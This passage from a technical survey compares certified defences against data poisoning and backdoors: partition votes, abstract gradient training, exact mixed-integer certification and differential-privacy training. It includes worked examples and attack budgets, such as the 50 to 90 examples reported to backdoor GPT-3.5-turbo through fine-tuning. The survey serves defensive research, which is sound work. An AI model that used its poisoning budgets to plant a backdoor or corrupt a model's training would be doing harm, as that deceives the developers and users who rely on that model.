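The size of the parts explains much of this difference. If each model needs m examples to learn the task, N examples are enough for N/m models, which can certify a prediction against at most N/(2m) changes. That is 1/(2m) of the data, or 2.5% for digits with 20 images per model and 0.05% for CIFAR-10 with 1,000. More data raises the number of certified changes but not the fraction. The limit for gradient filters does not depend on m, because their theorems do not guarantee that any individual prediction stays the same.

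Whether a certificate is large enough in practice depends on the attack. A certificate for nine images is far below the 500 that Geiping and colleagues altered in their main CIFAR-10 test. The certificate for tool calls covers 249 examples, more than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through fine-tuning, although the models and tasks were different.

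Much of the accuracy lost by voting is lost on rare inputs. Suppose a word appears in ten honest emails out of 100,000, and 250 models vote on whether an email is spam. At most ten of the models have seen the word in an honest email. Ten poisoned emails can change at most ten votes, so they cannot overturn a clear majority, whereas the same number of poisoned examples moved the prediction a long way in the regression example that satisfied Sever's guarantee. But if the word does distinguish spam from honest email, the ten models that might have learned this cannot overturn the majority either.

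## Can an analysis of gradient training certify individual predictions?

Certificates from partition votes and bagging assume that one poisoned example can control a model. An analysis of the gradient updates might prove that one example has less influence. To certify the prediction on a particular input, the analysis has to cover the whole training run and bound how much that prediction could change. It can't cover only one step, because an attacker can push the parameters a little further at every step. Some researchers track every parameter setting that an attacker could reach. Others add noise to training, which limits how much an attacker can change the probability of any outcome.

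### Tracking every reachable parameter setting

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced *abstract gradient training*, which keeps an interval for each parameter instead of a single value. The interval contains every value that the parameter could have under any permitted attack. Both ends start at the parameter's initial value. Each training step then updates the intervals as follows:

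1. For each example in the batch, calculate the range of outputs the network could give with parameters anywhere in their intervals.
2. Work backwards through the network to get a range for each component of the example's gradient.
3. Calculate the largest and smallest possible average gradient if the attacker corrupts n examples in the batch.
4. Subtract the largest average, times the step size, from the lower end of each parameter's interval, and the smallest from the upper end.

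An attacker who can replace examples with anything could produce arbitrarily large gradients. To get finite bounds, the developer clips every component of every gradient to between −κ and κ, both in the analysis and in the real training run. The n replacements can then add at most nκ to each component of the batch's total gradient in either direction. If the attacker can change features and labels only by limited amounts, the method works without clipping or any other change to the training algorithm.

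Suppose a linear regression has a single weight w, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1 after the earlier steps. The next batch has four examples.

| Example (x, y) | Gradient x(wx − y) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | w − 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 1.5) | w − 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| (1, 0.5) | w − 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (2, 2) | 4w − 4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The attacker may replace one example, and κ is 1. The average gradient is largest, at (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.525, if they replace the second example with one whose gradient is 1. The smallest average is −0.525, by the same reasoning. With a step size of 0.1, the interval for w grows from [0.9, 1.1] to [0.8475, 1.1525].

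If training ends here, the interval can certify predictions. Suppose the model outputs "yes" when w·x is above 1.5. For x = 2, the score is between 1.695 and 2.305, so no permitted attack changes the output, even if the attacker knew the input in advance. In a network with several classes, the prediction is safe if the lowest possible score for the predicted class is higher than the highest possible score for any other class.

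For a backdoor, the calculation also covers every input that a permitted trigger could produce. If a trigger can lower x from 2 to 1.7, the score could be as low as 1.44, and the certificate fails. The backdoor's success rate is at most the share of test inputs that the method cannot certify as correct in this way.

Unlike a bound on the clean gradient, this analysis can distinguish between inputs. If a word never appears in honest email, only poison widens the interval for its weight in a linear spam filter. With one replacement per batch of 1,000, κ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the interval extends by 1 in each direction over 10,000 steps. Emails that contain the word may lose their certificates as a result, but the wider interval doesn't affect emails without it.

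### How the bounds loosen

The intervals never shrink, even when real training would bring the possible parameter values closer together. Suppose the batch above contains no poison. A weight of 1.1 then has an average gradient of 0.175 and falls to 1.0825, while a weight of 0.9 rises to 0.9175. But to get the upper bound, the interval calculation combines the highest weight with the lowest gradient, although that gradient occurs only at the lowest weight. The resulting interval is [0.8825, 1.1175], which is wider than the original [0.9, 1.1].

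These errors compound at each step. In the earlier example, an attacker shifted the average gradient along one weight by b = 0.01 at every step, and the weight moved by only 0.01 when the curvature was ξ = 1. With a step size of η = 0.1, each real step multiplies the weight's distance from its best value by 1 − ηξ before adding the effect of the attacker's shift. Interval arithmetic multiplies by 1 + ηξ instead, so after 100 steps its bound on that distance is 138.

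The method is also less accurate for networks with many parameters, because it picks the n most damaging examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker has to use the same n examples for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues found that wider networks, deeper networks and higher learning rates all loosened the bounds, and that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The analysis typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

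The larger tests fine-tuned only the last layers of pretrained networks. In one, a small network learned to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, using batches of 6,000 images. Half of each batch showed a disease the network had not seen before, and the attacker could corrupt only those images. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the accuracy before fine-tuning until the attacker could change about 500 images per batch by 0.02 in each pixel value, or mislabel about 600. The guarantee was much weaker against triggers. Even without any poison, letting the attacker change each pixel of a test image by 0.009 reduced the guaranteed accuracy below 50%, although a tighter analysis of the test image might raise it.

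These budgets apply to each batch separately. An attacker could put all their poisoned images into one batch, so a certificate for 500 poisoned images per batch covers only 500 in the whole dataset.

The same intervals bound the average loss. On a dataset of household electricity use, Sosnin and colleagues obtained informative bounds on the average error of a network with 50 hidden units, even when the attacker could make limited changes to all the training examples. This is a much larger attack than any of the certificates for individual predictions cover, but a bound on the average error gives little information about the error for any one household.

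Against flipped labels on MNIST, a partition vote of 3,000 models had higher certified accuracy than Sosnin and colleagues' abstract gradient training at every budget tested. Abstract gradient training did better than the noise method of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but only for small numbers of flips. Its advantage is that it takes seconds and needs only one model.

### Computing the exact answer

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the width comes from the interval arithmetic. They trained a support vector machine with ten parameters on 128 points, using 14 batches, and let the attacker flip one label. The table shows the total width of the ten final intervals.

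| Method | Total width | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 |
| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 157 |
| Exact calculation, one batch at a time | 198.5 | 290 |
| Exact calculation of the whole run | 15.3 | 3,240 |

When they retrained the model with each possible flip, some flip reached each end of every exact interval, so no valid interval could be narrower. The method in the third row treats each batch exactly but passes only intervals on to the next, which loses the information about which parameter values can occur together. This loss causes most of the excess width, since the bounds are still 13 times too wide.

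The exact method uses *mixed-integer programming*, which solves optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. Each training example has one such variable, which is 1 if the attacker corrupts the example and 0 otherwise. Other variables represent the weights, outputs and gradients at each training step, and equations describe how training computes them from one another. A solver then searches for the largest and smallest values that each final weight can take.

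*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) adds the model's test predictions to the same problem, which also avoids losing information at the end of training. The best attack the solver has found so far gives a lower bound on the possible damage, and an easier version of the problem with fewer constraints gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, the solver has found the worst possible attack. If it runs out of time first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

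This works only at a very small scale, because mixed-integer problems are NP-hard in general. Sosnin and colleagues used linear models, between 80 and 320 training examples, and a one-hour time limit. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver proved it had found the worst attack for up to five flipped labels, but not for six or more. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100. Faster methods based on intervals or similar approximations could not guarantee a test accuracy above 0% in any of these experiments.

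The experiments measured total test error or training loss, which an availability attacker tries to increase. The same equations can handle targeted poisoning if the solver instead maximises the attacker's chance of success on one input, but Sosnin and colleagues report no tests of this.

Abstract gradient training and the exact method both assume fixed starting parameters and a fixed data order, which the attacker may know. A certificate therefore covers only one training run, and a developer who retrains with another random seed has to repeat the analysis.

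### Hiding each example's influence in noise

*Differential privacy* began as a way to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. A randomised training algorithm M satisfies it if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^λ · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and every set S of possible models. Seeing the finished model then reveals little about whether a particular person's record was in the data. The privacy parameter λ (usually written ε) limits the effect of one example, and δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails. The guarantee is called *pure* when δ is zero.

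The definition protects individual predictions because S can be any set, including the set of all models that misclassify one particular email. The limit therefore holds even if an attacker knows the email in advance. If the attacker changes k examples, the developer can treat the changes as made one at a time and apply the definition k times. With pure privacy, the probability of an error on that email rises by a factor of at most e^(kλ).

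Suppose λ is 0.1 and a model trained on clean data would misclassify the email with probability 1%. If the attacker changes ten examples, the probability is at most e × 1%, or about 2.7%. If they change 50, the formula gives 148%, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the probability of a correct answer instead limits the probability of misclassification to 99.3%, which is only slightly more useful.

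Since this holds for every input, it also holds on average, so the targeted risk is at most e^(kλ) times the average error on clean data, even though the attacker can choose different poison for each input. The learner that takes majority votes within groups has no such limit. The e^(kλ) limit holds only if the attacker cannot predict the random noise. It also applies only to the probability of an error before training, because a finished model either misclassifies the email or does not.

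The same limit applies to unpoisoned examples. If only ten training emails contain a certain word, and none of them is poisoned, they too can change the probability of any prediction by a factor of at most 2.7. Like a partition vote, a private learner therefore resists poisoning on rare inputs partly because it learns little about them.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved that private learners resist a small number of poisoned examples. They also designed attacks on two common types of private learner and confirmed that the attacks can succeed with enough poisoned examples.

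### Where the accuracy goes

DP-SGD is the standard private algorithm for neural networks. At each step, it shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a limit C, sums the gradients, and adds random noise to the total.

Suppose each step uses the whole dataset, and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation sC in every direction. An attacker who adds k examples can shift the total by at most kC per step, or TkC over T steps. The noise from different steps partly cancels out, so its standard deviation grows only to √T·sC. The attacker's push is therefore at most k√T/s standard deviations. By the same Neyman–Pearson argument as for noisy training images, an error probability of p can rise to at most

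Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + k√T/s).

For 100 steps and s = 50, five poisoned examples can raise a 1% error probability to at most 9%, and ten can raise it to at most 37%.

That much noise is tolerable in a small model but not in a large one. In a network with a million parameters, the noise at each step typically has length 50C × √1,000,000 = 50,000C. If the dataset has 50,000 examples, the sum of their gradients can't be longer than that, and is usually much shorter because the gradients point in different directions.

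In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested DP-SGD as a practical defence, often with too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. They had observed that poisoned gradients tend to be longer than clean ones and point in different directions. They call any defence that reduces these differences during training *gradient shaping*. For their targeted tests, they used the attack that Shafahi and colleagues had developed with photographs of dogs and fish.

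On records of customers' purchases, clipping alone cut the success rate of attacks with a single poisoned example from 46.58% to 9.33%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. Combining clipping with noise cut the success rate to about the same level, and the model lost 15% of its accuracy.

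Clipping did not stop attackers who could use several poisoned examples. On the purchase records, they still succeeded at least 94% of the time, although they needed more than five examples on average instead of about one. This is to be expected, since k clipped gradients can still push the model k times as far as one can. Adding enough noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy.

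### Certificates from noisy training

Hong and colleagues did not prove that any individual prediction was safe. Rose and Oprea describe the earlier result by Ma, Zhu and Hsu as a certificate for overall accuracy. They credit *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) with extending it to individual inputs.

Liu and colleagues train many models with DP-SGD, each with different noise, and let them vote. As in bagging, the votes give cautious estimates of p₁ and p₂, the probabilities of the two most common answers. With pure privacy, k changes can reduce p₁ to p₁e^(−kλ) at worst and raise p₂ to p₂e^(kλ). The prediction is therefore safe as long as

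k < ln(p₁/p₂)/(2λ).

For p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the certificate covers 14 changes. Liu and colleagues get larger certificates by using Rényi differential privacy, a more precise measure of privacy.

In the reported results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, 52.21% of test images were both correctly classified and certified against 80 insertions or deletions. The best competing method reached 27.23%, in a comparison that included bagging and partition votes. More noise produced larger certificates but made the models less accurate on clean data. The method also takes a lot of computation, as it required 1,000 models for Fashion-MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10.

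The printed proof may overstate these certificates because it appears to treat a batch with several poisoned examples as if it contained only one. Its calculation of the chance that a batch contains any poisoned examples is correct. With 80 poisoned examples, 60,000 training images and batches of 128, about 1.3% of batches would contain two or more, and their combined effect could be correspondingly larger.

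*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives the tightest possible smoothing certificates for DP-SGD when the attacker adds and removes examples. It calculates the smallest possible δ for every λ instead of using a single (λ, δ) pair, so less information is lost when several sources of noise are combined. Adding noise to the test input as well gives a certificate that covers both the poison and the trigger.

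### What a gradient filter would still need

Sever's theorem bounds the clean gradient at the parameters returned by training. Filtering at every step bounds the error in the average gradient at that step's parameters. Neither result limits how far poison can move the parameters or how much a given prediction depends on them.

A filter could certify a prediction under three further conditions:

- Its error is at most a known number b at every parameter setting that the attacker could steer training towards.
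- Training is stable, so that small errors in the gradient do not grow into large differences in the parameters.
- The model's score for the input is far enough from the decision boundary to remain on the same side after any change in the parameters that is still possible.

The last condition is the margin check from the section on average loss. The second depends on the shape of the clean loss. The table shows how far apart the parameters of two training runs can be if they start from the same point, but one follows the exact clean gradient and the other follows a gradient that is wrong by up to b at each step. It assumes that the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance and that the step size η is small enough. The last column uses b = 0.01, η = 0.1 and ξ = L = 1.

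| Clean loss | Largest distance after T steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | b/ξ | 0.01 |
| Convex | ηbT | 0.1 |
| Not convex | (b/L)((1 + ηL)ᵀ − 1) | 138 |

For a neural network, this general argument is no better than interval arithmetic. Real training may be far more stable, but the filter's theorem does not prove this.

The first condition is also hard to meet. The value b = 0.01 comes from Sever's formula, with its constants omitted, for ten poisoned examples in 100,000 and σ = 1. RandEigen's proven bound on the expected error is never below 116σ, so even in the strongly convex case it would allow the parameters to move by 116σ/ξ.

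A certificate could rely on added noise instead of stability. If the filter's error is at most b on both the clean and the poisoned data, the two filtered averages differ by at most 2b. Adding noise with standard deviation u in every direction at each of T steps limits the attacker's total influence to 2b√T/u standard deviations. With b = 0.01, T = 10,000 and u = 2, this limit is one standard deviation. A 1% error probability could then rise to at most 9%, plus the probability that the filter's error exceeds b at some step. But this noise is twice the largest standard deviation of the honest gradients in any direction, so a large network would probably learn very little.

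The final table compares the main types of guarantee. Its example budgets come from different datasets and kinds of attack, so they show only rough scale.

| Method | Quantity bounded | Protects an input the attacker knows? | Example budget | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sever | Gradient of the clean loss | No | About 3% of the data | Honest gradients vary little at every permitted setting | A few refits |
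| Parameter recovery plus margin | Distance from the best clean parameters | Yes, if the score is far enough from zero | 10 examples in 100,000 | Strongly convex loss, known constants | Little learning about rare features if a penalty supplies the convexity |
| Partition vote | Number of votes the attacker can change | Yes | 9 images on CIFAR-10 | Repeatable training | 50 models and lower accuracy |
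| Sampling plus noise (Rose and Oprea) | Difference between noised clean and poisoned data | Yes | 2% of images of two digits, with small changes | Limited change to each example, unpredictable noise | Thousands of models and lower accuracy |
| Abstract gradient training | Range of each parameter | Yes | 500 slightly altered retinal scans | Fixed starting point and data order | Under twice the training time, but loose bounds |
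| Exact certification | Worst result on a chosen measure | Yes, if the measure is that input's prediction | 5 flipped labels out of 100 | Fixed starting point and data order, very small model | Up to an hour for a linear model |
| Differential privacy | Change in the probability of any outcome | Yes | 80 insertions or deletions on Fashion-MNIST | Clipped gradients, unpredictable noise | 1,000 models and lower accuracy |
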